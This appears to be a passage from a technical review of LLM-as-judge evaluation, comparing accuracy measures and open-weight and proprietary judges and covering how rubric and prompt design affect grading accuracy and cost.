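The choice of measure can change which judge ranks higher. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 labelled answers, 83 of which break a safety rule. Judge A finds 63 of the violations and raises 133 false alarms. Judge B finds 47 and raises 69 false alarms. B scores higher on F1, accuracy (0.90 to 0.85) and macro-F1 (0.71 to 0.68), but A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75).

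Collot and colleagues regard A as the better judge because they want to compare how often models break the rules, and the measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by $J$. Someone who sends every flagged answer to a human reviewer might still prefer B, because 41% of the answers it flags are real violations, compared with 32% for A, and the reviewers would have 116 answers to read instead of 196.

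They also simulated 100,000 selections, each with three candidate judges and five models to rank. Choosing by balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked the models best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulation drew both error rates at random between 0 and 1, which makes half the candidates worse than guessing, so the gaps may not be the same size for a shortlist of competent judges.

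Collot and colleagues also object that kappa measures consistency between two raters, and that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. This objection is weaker for rubric grading, because reference labels for rubrics are often closer to a second opinion than to a known truth. Kappa's dependence on the mix of labels is still a good reason not to select a judge by kappa alone.

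### Published error shares that are not error rates

Mahmoud and colleagues report three figures for each candidate judge: its agreement with the panel of stronger models, "FP%" and "FN%". They describe the last two as false-positive and false-negative rates. For GPT-4o-mini on medical answers, the figures are 82.9, 10.3 and 6.8. Each judge's three figures add up to 100, apart from rounding.

Agreement and the two kinds of error add up to 100% when each is a share of all verdicts. In the 1,000-verdict example, these shares are 81.5%, 15% and 3.5%. The false-positive and false-negative rates are 50% and 5%, and adding them to agreement gives 136.5%, because each rate has its own denominator. Mahmoud and colleagues' percentages add up to 100%, so they are shares of all verdicts rather than true error rates.

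Converting them requires the share of criteria truly met, $p$:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\text{FP share}}{1-p} \qquad \text{TPR} = 1-\frac{\text{FN share}}{p}$$

The nearest available value comes from a separate analysis in the same study, in which the policy's medical answers before training met 29.2% of the rubric criteria by weight. This figure is weighted and comes from other prompts, so the rates converted with it are estimates.

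| Judge, medical answers | Agreement | FP share | FN share | Estimated FPR | Estimated TPR | Estimated J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 7% | 89% | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 15% | 77% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% | 52% | 97% | 0.44 |

The conversion shows that GPT-4o-mini was more likely to misjudge a met criterion than an unmet one. It wrongly rejected about 23% of met criteria and wrongly accepted about 15% of unmet ones. The published figures make it look mainly too lenient because unmet criteria were more than twice as common as met ones, so false positives outnumbered false negatives.

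Qwen3-30B-A3B has rates of about 0.97 and 0.52, very close to the example judge's 0.95 and 0.50. Its agreement is 62%, compared with 81.5% for the example judge, and almost all of the difference comes from the mix of criteria.

These estimates depend on $p$. A stricter count in the same study, which treats a criterion as met only when all three panel models accept it, puts $p$ at 24.6%. GPT-4o-mini's true-positive rate then falls to 72% and its false-positive rate to 14%. If half the criteria had been met, the same published shares would give a true-positive rate of 86% and a false-positive rate of 21%. GPT-4o-mini's false-positive rate is 2.1 times that of GPT-OSS-120B whatever the value of $p$, because all the judges graded the same answers.

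### Measures for scores on a scale

Ratings from 1 to 10 and total rubric scores need other measures, because a judge can be slightly wrong or very wrong. Write $s_i$ for the judge's score on answer $i$ and $h_i$ for the human score, across $n$ answers. The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap, and the signed bias is the average gap with its direction kept:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |s_i-h_i| \qquad \text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i-h_i)$$

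Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, whatever their level:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(h_i-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2\,\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}}$$

Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it measures only whether the judge puts the answers in the right order.

Quadratic-weighted kappa extends Cohen's kappa to ordered levels by penalising each disagreement by the square of its distance. If $O_{ab}$ is the number of answers that the judge places at level $a$ and people at level $b$, and $E_{ab}$ is the number expected by chance, then

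$$\kappa_w = 1-\frac{\sum_{a,b}(a-b)^2\,O_{ab}}{\sum_{a,b}(a-b)^2\,E_{ab}}$$

A miss by two levels costs four times as much as a miss by one. With linear weights it costs only twice as much.

The intraclass correlation, in its usual form for absolute agreement, is the share of all variation in the scores that comes from real differences between answers:

$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}+\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

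The middle term in the denominator is the variation that arises because some raters are stricter than others. ICC(2,k) measures the reliability of the average score from $k$ raters. It divides the last two terms by $k$, so it is higher than the ICC for one rater.

Suppose human graders give five answers scores of 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80 points. One judge scores every answer 20 points higher than they did, and another gives every answer 50.

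| Measure | Question it answers | Judge that adds 20 | Judge that always gives 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | How far off is a typical score? | 20 | 16 |
| Signed bias | Are scores too high or too low overall? | +20 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation | Do scores rise and fall with people's? | 1.00 | undefined |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | Do the levels match, with large misses counting most? | 0.67 | 0 |
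| ICC(2,1) | How much of the variation is real difference between answers? | 0.71 | 0 |

Neither error measures nor ranking measures are sufficient alone. The constant judge does better on mean absolute error and bias, though it can't tell a good answer from a bad one. The first judge orders the answers perfectly, which is enough for ranking them, but its scores would mislead if compared with a fixed pass mark.

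Weighted kappas are also unstable when nearly every answer gets the same rating. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, found that they could then vary widely and even be negative. On well-spread counts, the measures were similar, with a linear-weighted kappa of 0.91, a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.85 and a Pearson correlation of 0.86. A quadratic value below the linear one suggests a few large disagreements instead of many small ones.

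A judge can look more reliable on single criteria than on the scores built from them. Yan and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with physicians on 292 criteria from 50 cases. Its macro-F1 was 0.76, against 0.89 between the two physicians, but its case scores had a correlation of only 0.54 with theirs. Each verdict strongly affects the case score, because a case has only about six criteria, with weights between −10 and 10. With 50 cases, the 95% interval for the correlation is wide, from about 0.31 to 0.71. A judge that gave one overall rating without the rubric had a correlation of 0.26.

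### Consistency with itself and agreement with people

A judge's scores can also be compared with its own scores from an earlier run. *Rating Roulette* (2025) uses Krippendorff's alpha to measure both this self-consistency and agreement with people. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it can handle several raters, missing ratings and different kinds of scale. Self-consistency is computed without human labels, so it cannot show whether the scores are right.

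*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured both properties for two small open-weight judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-2 (124 million parameters) generated three answers to each of 100 questions. Nine people scored every answer from 0 to 100, and each judge scored every answer three times under the same rubric.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
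| Pearson correlation with people (95% interval) | 0.275 (0.145 to 0.405) | 0.340 (0.178 to 0.491) |
| Spearman correlation with people | 0.258 | 0.303 |
| Mean absolute error, points | 27.71 | 18.64 |
| Signed bias, points | +23.04 | +9.54 |

The more consistent judge was less accurate on every measure. Consistency is easy to obtain, since a model set to always pick the most likely next word will nearly always repeat its score, whether or not the score is right. Much of LLaMA-3-8B's error came from scoring too high. Subtracting 23 points from all its scores would remove this bias but leave the correlation at 0.275. GRPO subtracts each group's average reward, so a constant bias cancels out, but the poor ranking remains.

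Disagreement between the annotators cannot explain the low correlations. Pairs of annotators correlated at 0.967 on average, which is unusually high for people grading free text. The study's ICC(2,k) of 0.996 is the reliability of the nine annotators' average score, and corresponds to about 0.965 for a single annotator. The two judges correlated at 0.531 with each other, more than either did with people, so a developer who used one to check the other would have overestimated how well both agreed with people.

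The results also varied by subject. On 60 mathematics answers, LLaMA-3-8B's correlation with human judgments was 0.026 and Qwen2.5-7B's was 0.506. On factual questions, both correlations were higher, at 0.592 and 0.678.

Tiwari's correlations are a poor guide to what current judges can do. Both judges date from 2024 and have at most 8 billion parameters, and the study used one prompt and overall scores instead of a separate verdict on each criterion. The answers came from GPT-2, a 2019 model that writes very weak ones, and half were no longer than 77 characters. A judge might do better or worse on the longer, more competent answers that people now want graded. The correlations also pool answers to different questions, whereas GRPO depends on how well a judge orders answers to the same question. But the finding that a judge can be consistent without being accurate does not depend on these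 details. *Reliability without Validity* found the same in judges that compare two answers, where alpha across repeated runs could exceed 0.95 while the judge strongly favoured an answer because of its position in the prompt.

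## How open-weight judges compare with proprietary ones

In tests published in 2026, the best open-weight judges usually came within a few points of the best proprietary ones and sometimes matched or beat them. Both groups also included much worse judges, so whether a model's weights are open is a poor predictor of how well it grades.

Four studies directly compare open-weight and proprietary judges. Peng and colleagues used human labels on research reports and coding records, and ran the proprietary judges in April and May 2026. Mahmoud and colleagues, writing in May, measured agreement with a panel of three stronger models and also compared some judges with human experts. Hisada and colleagues published the newest comparison in November, using physicians' labels on medical answers in Japanese. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) used labels from other models to test how well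 judges could tell whether answers followed instructions, such as a required format or a word limit.

| Test | Best proprietary judge | Best open-weight judge | Proprietary lead | Range among proprietary judges | Range among open-weight judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports (Peng and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 94.7 | Kimi K2.6, 92.2 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 40.6 |
| Coding records (Peng and colleagues) | GPT-5.4, 89.4 | Kimi K2.6, 84.3 | 5.1 | 10.7 | 22.6 |
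| Medical answers (Mahmoud and colleagues) | GPT-5, 92.6 | GPT-OSS-120B, 92.1 | 0.5 | 9.7 | 30.2 |
| Science answers (Mahmoud and colleagues) | GPT-5, 93.0 | GPT-OSS-120B, 92.1 | 0.9 | 17.2 | 24.6 |
| Instructions, easier cases (Pan and colleagues) | o3-mini, 87.2 | Qwen3-235B, 89.9 | −2.7 | 2.8 | 26.1 |
| Instructions, harder cases (Pan and colleagues) | Gemini 3 Pro, 83.0 | GPT-OSS-120B, 75.9 | 7.1 | 27.4 | 16.7 |
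| Medical answers in Japanese (Hisada and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5.5, 85.0 | Qwen3.8-27B, 85.1 | −0.1 | 5.5 | one model |

The scores are balanced accuracy for Peng and Pan, agreement for Mahmoud, and macro-F1 multiplied by 100 for Hisada, so they are comparable only within a row. The table omits models that helped set the labels.

In every row with several open-weight judges, the range among them is larger than the gap between the best open-weight judge and the best proprietary one. The same is true of the proprietary judges. Llama-3.1-8B, a very weak model from 2024, widens the open-weight range in the first two rows. Without it, those ranges shrink to 6.6 and 13.5 points, still more than twice the best proprietary judge's lead.

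### Research reports and coding records

The full RuVerBench results show how the 18 judges compare on both kinds of material. The scores are balanced accuracy in percent.

| Judge | Weights | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | proprietary | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | proprietary | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | open | 91.5 | 80.8 |
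| GPT-5.4 | proprietary | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | proprietary | 91.3 | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 90.8 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | proprietary | 90.6 | 79.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | open | 90.2 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | open | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | proprietary | 89.4 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | open | 89.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | open | 89.3 | 70.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | open | 88.9 | 77.1 |
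| MiMo v2.5 Pro | open | 88.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | open | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | open | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | open | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Average of the two human groups | | 94.5 | 90.5 |

On research reports, most judges had similar scores. Nine scored above 90%, including four open-weight judges, and five open-weight judges scored higher than the proprietary Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kimi K2.6 scored 2.3 points below the human average.

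The differences between judges are clearer on coding records, which are about seven times as long as the research reports. Peng and colleagues attribute the lower scores to how much a judge has to track. A coding record contains ordered tool calls, failed attempts, reversals and repairs, and the evidence for one criterion may be spread across several of these. For example, to decide whether an agent always used a tool correctly, the judge has to find and check every call to it.

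The smaller open-weight models lost the most on coding records. Compared with their scores on research reports, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost 18.5 points, Qwen3.5-9B lost 16.5, GPT-OSS-120B lost 11.8 and Kimi K2.6 lost 7.9. Several proprietary models also fell sharply, including Seed 2.0 Pro, which lost 12.6 points. GPT-5.4 lost only 2.0, which is why the gap between the leaders widened. Gemini 3.1 Pro led Kimi K2.6 by 2.5 points on reports and 2.2 on coding records, so its lead did not grow on the longer material.

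How hard a criterion is to grade also depends on its subject. On criteria about whether the agent did the requested task, the open-weight GLM-5.1 scored highest, at 87.1%, and GPT-OSS-120B reached 84.9%, close to GPT-5.4's 86.4%. On criteria about tool use, GPT-5.4 scored 89.7% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 86.4%, but GPT-OSS-120B scored only 73.6% and GPT-OSS-20B 59.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored low on these, at 72.1%. Only about 92 criteria concern tool use, so the tool-use scores are imprecise.

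No experiment varied length alone. The coding records also differ from the reports in subject, kind of criterion and share of criteria met, and any of these could contribute to the lower scores. The coding records contain only 145 unmet criteria, so a score near 85% has a margin of error of at least 3 points on either side. That is too wide to separate Kimi K2.6 from DeepSeek V4 Pro or from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Variation between runs adds less uncertainty. For the six judges that the researchers ran repeatedly, the standard deviation of the coding score was between 0.25 and 1.08 points.

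The settings may have put the GPT-OSS models at a disadvantage. The researchers allowed them at most 16,000 tokens, compared with at least 64,000 for every other judge except Llama. When the software could not read a verdict from a judge's output, it assigned one at random. If the GPT-OSS models sometimes ran out of tokens while reasoning about a long record, some of their verdicts were random. The researchers do not report how many such cases there were.

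### Medical and science answers

The gaps between the best judges are smaller when the answers are shorter. Mahmoud and colleagues found the following agreement between each candidate judge and the majority of their panel.

| Judge | Weights | Agreement, medical | Agreement, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | proprietary | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | open | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | proprietary | 91.0% | 90.4% |
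| GPT-OSS-20B | open | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | proprietary | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | proprietary | 82.9% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | open | 61.9% | 67.5% |

Every judge received the same prompt, but the study does not report how much reasoning each model did or what sampling settings it used. This omission matters for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which can run with or without a separate reasoning stage. Its low score may apply only to the configuration tested.

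GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel less often than the panel members agreed with one another, but it agreed with human experts about as well as they did. The panel members' extra agreement may therefore come from shared habits rather than better judgement. The agreement table may also be biased, because OpenAI developed both the first six judges in the table and GPT-5.4, one of the three panel members. If models from one developer make similar mistakes, the panel could overstate those judges' accuracy. The expert labels avoid this possible bias.

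Hisada and colleagues compared more recent models on 997 verdicts that physicians had settled. The table gives the average size of the error in the case score, which is the total rubric score for one answer.

| Judge | Separate reasoning | Macro-F1 | Error in case score | Price per 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B (open-weight) | off | 0.851 | 0.144 | own hardware |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not stated | 0.850 | 0.187 | $5.86 |
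| Gemini 3.8 Flash | default | 0.847 | 0.197 | $1.35 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | low | 0.846 | 0.184 | $0.84 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open-weight) | medium | 0.825 | 0.180 | own hardware |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | off | 0.824 | 0.226 | $2.26 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open-weight) | low | 0.820 | 0.189 | own hardware |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | low | 0.820 | 0.216 | $2.23 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | not stated | 0.795 | 0.261 | $1.11 |

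Qwen, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, matched Claude Opus 5.5 here. GPT-6.1-Sol was clearly worse than Qwen, with a 95% interval of 0.026 to 0.086 for the gap. GPT-6.1-Sol also scored the answers 0.219 too low on average, compared with 0.046 for Qwen without separate reasoning. The choice between these two judges would considerably change every model's result in a benchmark that reports average scores.

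Qwen3.8-27B could not have gained from favouring its own family's answers, because the graded answers came from Claude, Gemini and GPT models. But it was the only open-weight model among the candidates, so the study shows only that one such model can match the leading proprietary judges on this material.

### Instruction-following criteria

The proprietary judges' largest lead in the first table, 7.1 points, is on the harder cases in RubricEval. Pan and colleagues selected and labelled those cases in a way that affects how much weight this lead deserves.

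The researchers started with 20,685 criteria that people had written or checked, together with answers from a range of openly available models. Four judges graded each full rubric, and the researchers kept only the criteria on which the judges disagreed. The same judges then graded each remaining criterion separately. When all four agreed this time, their verdict became the label, which produced 2,034 easier cases. When they still disagreed, OpenAI's o3 and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 read the four judges' reasons and gave their own verdicts. The 1,452 cases on which these two models agreed became the harder set.

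When two people labelled a random sample of 160 cases from both sets, they agreed with 85% of the labels. A judge that always gave the same verdicts as those people would therefore score about 15 points below perfect agreement. DeepSeek-R1, judging without the other models' reasons, reached a balanced accuracy of only 73.6% on the harder labels it had helped to set. Selecting cases that divided the four judges can also distort the ranking, because any model that served as one of those judges will look worse on them.

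Even on the harder set, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B beat three proprietary judges. It scored 75.9%, compared with 72.3% for GPT-5.1, 63.1% for GPT-4.1 and 55.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two other proprietary judges, Gemini 3 Flash (79.9%) and Gemini 3 Pro (83.0%), scored higher than GPT-OSS-120B.

Most of Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-OSS-120B comes from compositional instructions, which contain conditions or chains of steps, such as "if the text is a complaint, apologise first; otherwise summarise it". The judge has to work out which branch applies before it can check the criterion. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.9% on these instructions and GPT-OSS-120B scored 61.8%. On the other three kinds, Gemini 3 Pro led by 1.6 points and 5.5 points on two and trailed by 0.5 points on the third. The overall score weights all four kinds equally, although only 110 of the 1,452 harder cases are compositional. Weighting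 each kind by its number of cases would reduce the lead from 7.1 points to about 3.4. A developer whose rubrics contain few conditional requirements can expect a smaller difference than the published 7.1 points.

Two proprietary judges can also differ widely. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on another instruction-following benchmark. When the judges received the whole rubric in one request and gave no explanations, GPT-4o marked 80% of the requirements as met and GPT-5.1 marked 55%. With separate requests and explanations, the three judges' scores were closer, ranging from 62% to 74%.

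### Generation, reasoning and size

Some evidence from older models supports the claim that open-weight judges are worse. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and Mixtral-8x22B, all from 2024, on ratings of summaries, dialogue and general answers. The paper concluded that proprietary models such as GPT-4o were more consistent and matched human ratings better than open-weight models such as Llama. However, the proprietary models were not more consistent in every test. With human-written rubrics, Qwen2.5-72B's ratings stayed the same after examples were added to the prompt more often than GPT-4o's did on both summarisation datasets (73% against 68%, and 72% against 69%).

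Newer open-weight models have outperformed both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. On the easier RubricEval cases, GPT-4o scored 84.4%, compared with 89.6% for GPT-OSS-120B and 89.9% for Qwen3-235B. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel 7.5 points more often than GPT-4o-mini did on medical answers and 15 points more often on science answers.

The same improvement appears within the Qwen family. On the easier RubricEval cases, balanced accuracy rose from 65.2% for Qwen2.5-7B to 81.7% for Qwen3-8B, a slightly larger model from the next generation. Qwen3-8B also beat Qwen2.5-32B (76.6%), which has four times as many parameters.

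Size made less difference among the Qwen3.5 models that Peng and colleagues tested. On research reports, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 88.1% and the 122-billion-parameter model scored 89.3%. Total size is also a poor guide to the computation behind each verdict. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token (the "A3B" in its name). On coding records, it scored slightly below the 9-billion-parameter model, which uses all of its parameters.

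Size may still help with long transcripts. In three families, the larger model's lead over the smaller one was wider on coding records than on reports. It rose from 1.2 to 3.4 points between the largest and smallest Qwen3.5 models, from 3.3 to 4.8 between the two GPT-OSS models, and from 0.6 to 2.5 between the two DeepSeek V4 models. Each change is small compared with the margin of error, but all three go in the same direction. Among older models, size made a large difference even on short answers. Llama-3.3-70B scored 19 points higher than Llama-3.1-8B on the easier RubricEval cases, although part of that gap may come from Llama-3.3 being a newer version.

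Reasoning before the verdict helped judges in one study but not in another. When Pan and colleagues asked judges to explain each verdict before giving it, balanced accuracy rose from 69.0% to 77.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 75.5% to 82.2% for GPT-4.1. The open-weight Qwen2.5-32B with explanations therefore scored higher than the proprietary GPT-4.1 without them. In Hisada and colleagues' test, however, turning on a separate reasoning stage lowered Qwen3.8-27B's macro-F1 from 0.851 to 0.825 or less, and a low level of reasoning made almost no difference for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

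These results are compatible because Hisada and colleagues prompt the judge to write an explanation before its verdict, even when separate reasoning is off. That short explanation may provide most of the benefit and leave little for longer reasoning to add. On medical criteria, longer reasoning may even lead a judge to raise objections that the physicians did not share. Qwen3.8-27B scored answers lower with reasoning on, which fits this account but does not establish it.

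The order of explanation and verdict may also have contributed to Llama-3.1-8B's poor result on research reports, where it scored 51.6%, close to chance. It was the only judge that Peng and colleagues ran without a reasoning stage, and their prompt for reports required the answer to begin with "yes" or "no", so its verdict came before any analysis. The prompt for coding records put the explanation first, and Llama scored 10 points higher on them, although nearly every other judge scored lower on coding records than on reports. The 51.6% probably understates what Llama can do with a better prompt, though its coding score was still the lowest of the 18 judges.

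### What the judges cost

Hisada and colleagues measured Qwen3.8-27B at 6,552 verdicts an hour on one graphics processor (GPU) with 96 GB of memory. At October 2026 list prices, with the discount for requests that can wait, the same number of verdicts would cost about $5.50 from Gemini 3.8 Flash on its low setting and $38 from Claude Opus 5.5. Qwen is cheaper than both if the GPU costs less than $5.50 an hour and is kept busy. Medium reasoning makes Qwen less accurate and cuts its output to 1,597 verdicts an hour, which lowers the break-even GPU price to about $1.34 an hour.

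Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training run involved about a million answers. A sample of 500 of their prompts averaged 26 criteria each, so judging every criterion separately would take about 26 million requests. At the same cost per request as in the Japanese test, this would cost roughly $22,000 with Gemini 3.8 Flash on its low setting and $152,000 with Claude Opus 5.5. Qwen3.8-27B would need about 4,000 GPU-hours, about seven times the 576 reported for the training run itself, although on a different type of GPU. Grading the whole rubric in one request avoids most of this cost and computation but may reduce accuracy.

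### Models that still need testing

None of the four studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest proprietary models available in December 2026. With these models, the proprietary lead may differ from what the studies measured, especially on long transcripts, where the best judge in the spring still made errors on about a tenth of criteria.

The evidence on open-weight judges also has gaps. Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 did well at grading reports and coding records, but none of the medical comparisons included them. Qwen3.8-27B did well at grading medical answers but has no published score on RuVerBench. Hisada and colleagues used Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write answers for their benchmark but did not test either as a judge.

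GPT-OSS-120B appears in three of the four studies, and its results show the risk of using a judge's performance in one domain to estimate missing results in another. It agreed with medical and science experts about as well as the leading proprietary models did, but it ranked fourteenth of 18 judges on research reports and twelfth on coding records.

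## Setting up the judge: rubric, prompt, calls and votes

A judge's accuracy depends on its instructions as well as on the model. In one test, stricter wording in the prompt raised an open-weight judge's balanced accuracy by almost 12 points. That gain is larger than the best proprietary judge's lead over the best open-weight judge in any of the four studies compared above. A developer has to decide what the rubric contains, how to word the prompt, how many criteria to put in each request and how many times to repeat the request.

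### What the rubric should contain

A rubric can include an official answer, a list of criteria and, for criteria with several levels, a description of each level. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) removed these parts in stages to find which ones a judge needs.

Lin took 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Two proprietary models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered them at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and the same six configurations graded all the answers. As a check, they also graded an empty sheet and a sheet of official answers. For the 12 questions with the most detailed rubrics, they regraded everything twice, first without the criteria and levels, then also without the official answer.

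With the full rubric, the intraclass correlation, which measures how closely the judges' scores matched one another, was 0.880. It was 0.888 when the judges had only the official answer and fell to 0.628 when they had neither. Without the official answer, scores also rose by 0.074 of full marks. The judges could still separate better answers from worse ones on a mathematics question and a civics question they could solve themselves. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the spread of scores shrank to about a third. Higher reasoning effort, which had made almost no difference before, now brought scores closer to those given with the full rubric. A judge without the answer has to work it out before grading, so its scores depend more on its own knowledge.

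These results come from only 12 questions. Three are essay questions for which exam boards publish no official answer, so without the criteria, the judges had only the question to grade against. No person graded the answers, so the 0.888 measures only agreement among the judges, who could have shared the same mistakes. Empty sheets always scored zero and official answers averaged 0.990, which rules out gross errors but is little evidence of how well the judges graded answers in between.

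Many rubrics have no official answer, because some requests, such as those for medical advice, can have many good replies. The criteria must then include the facts the judge would otherwise need to know. In the burn example, the criterion "names at least one specific sign that calls for medical care" relies on the judge's medical knowledge. Adding "such as white or charred skin, or a burn larger than the person's hand" would reduce that reliance.

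Lin found that the choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores, and that two more expensive models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, graded no more reliably. Lin's cheapest judge was a recent proprietary model, however, so the result doesn't show that any small open-weight model would be adequate. Studies that included weaker models found large differences between judges using the same rubric. *AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested models on grading school science answers against the official scoring rubric. GPT-4o's quadratic-weighted kappa with human graders was 0.701, while Llama-3.1-8B's was 0.150. On synthetic chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini-3-Flash matched the reference label 60.4% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B matched it 19.4% of the time and had a kappa of about zero.

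A good rubric can't make up for a judge that weak. Newer small models such as Qwen3.5-9B or GPT-OSS-20B may do better, but nobody has repeated Lin's test on them. A developer can repeat it by having the model grade the labelled sample with and without the reference answer. If accuracy falls sharply without the reference answer, the judge is likely to do badly on criteria that leave out the facts it needs.

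The wording of a criterion can matter as much as its content. In *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026) graded answers from a university programming course. One rubric line deducted a point if the student didn't "explicitly" mention division by zero, and GPT-4o often penalised students who wrote that you cannot divide by 0. The researchers changed the line to ask whether the student had "somehow" explained or mentioned it, and the share of wrongly scored answers fell from 45% to 14%. The 14% figure pools several other models and prompts, so the new wording may not account for the whole improvement.

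### How to word the prompt

Peng and colleagues tested two additions to their usual prompt on a fixed 20% of RuVerBench. The strict version told judges to accept a criterion only if the output met it explicitly and completely, while the flexible version told them to accept equivalent wording. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in points, with the judges ordered from strongest to weakest on coding records.

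| Judge | Coding, strict | Coding, flexible | Reports, strict | Reports, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −9.2 | −2.5 | −4.0 | +1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.0 | −8.1 | −2.5 | −1.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | −4.6 | −4.1 | −2.9 | +2.4 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro (proprietary) | +2.8 | +1.8 | +1.0 | −0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +8.5 | −5.6 | −2.6 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +11.8 | −5.2 | +0.4 | −0.7 |

Strict wording probably makes any judge answer "not met" more often. That helps a judge that accepts too much and hurts one that is already strict enough, which would explain why the same sentence helped Qwen3.5-27B and hurt Kimi K2.6. Separate error rates for met and unmet criteria would test this explanation, but the study reports only the combined score. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to the prompt. The coding results only partly support this, because Kimi K2.6's score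 changed more than GPT-OSS-120B's even though Kimi K2.6 is the strongest of the six judges.

The sizes of these changes are uncertain because they were measured on only a fifth of the coding benchmark, about 169 verdicts. If the subset has the same mix of labels as the whole, only about 29 of those verdicts concern unmet criteria, or about seven in each of the four categories. Changing one verdict on an unmet criterion would then move the overall score by about 1.7 points, so Qwen3.5-27B's gain could come from about seven verdicts. If the changes held on the full benchmark, Qwen3.5-27B would rise from 74.0 to about 86 and Kimi K2.6 would fall from 84.3 to about 75. A ranking of judges under one prompt therefore partly reflects which models that prompt suits.

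The prompt can also include graded examples. Rao and Callison-Burch gave Gemini-3-Flash five graded chemistry answers, chosen so that "met" and "not met" were both well represented. Accuracy on 819 verdicts rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. On the chatbot conversations, removing three examples lowered exact agreement by 0.6 points for Gemini-3-Flash and 2.7 for GPT-5.4-nano, but raised it by 2.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each configuration once on 80 conversations, so differences this small may be due to chance.

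Letting software rewrite the prompt has worked less well. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, compared ways of using five proprietary models to predict expert scores. In one method, a model expanded the rubric with a grader persona, detailed rules and worked examples. This raised GPT-4.1's average error from 0.098 to 0.436 of the scale on HarmBench, a test of whether chatbots comply with harmful requests, but made almost no difference on school essays. Another method used DSPy, a program that searches for better prompts, and tuned them on synthetic answers. This raised GPT-4o's error on the essays from 0.119 to 0.333. The researchers suspect that the prompts had adapted to the synthetic answers and didn't suit real ones.

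### Finding the evidence before scoring

Wang and colleagues split grading into two requests. In the first, the model lists evidence from the answer that is relevant to the rubric, such as whether the student draws a valid conclusion and how many improvements to the experiment the student suggests. In the second, it receives the list, the answer and the rubric, and gives a score. The table shows the model's quadratic-weighted kappa with human graders when it scored directly and when it listed the evidence first.

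| Material | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science answers | 0.701 → 0.717 | 0.533 → 0.504 | 0.150 → 0.261 |
| Biology answers | 0.681 → 0.743 | 0.704 → 0.660 | 0.087 → 0.063 |
| English answers | 0.540 → 0.629 | 0.422 → 0.490 | 0.354 → 0.447 |
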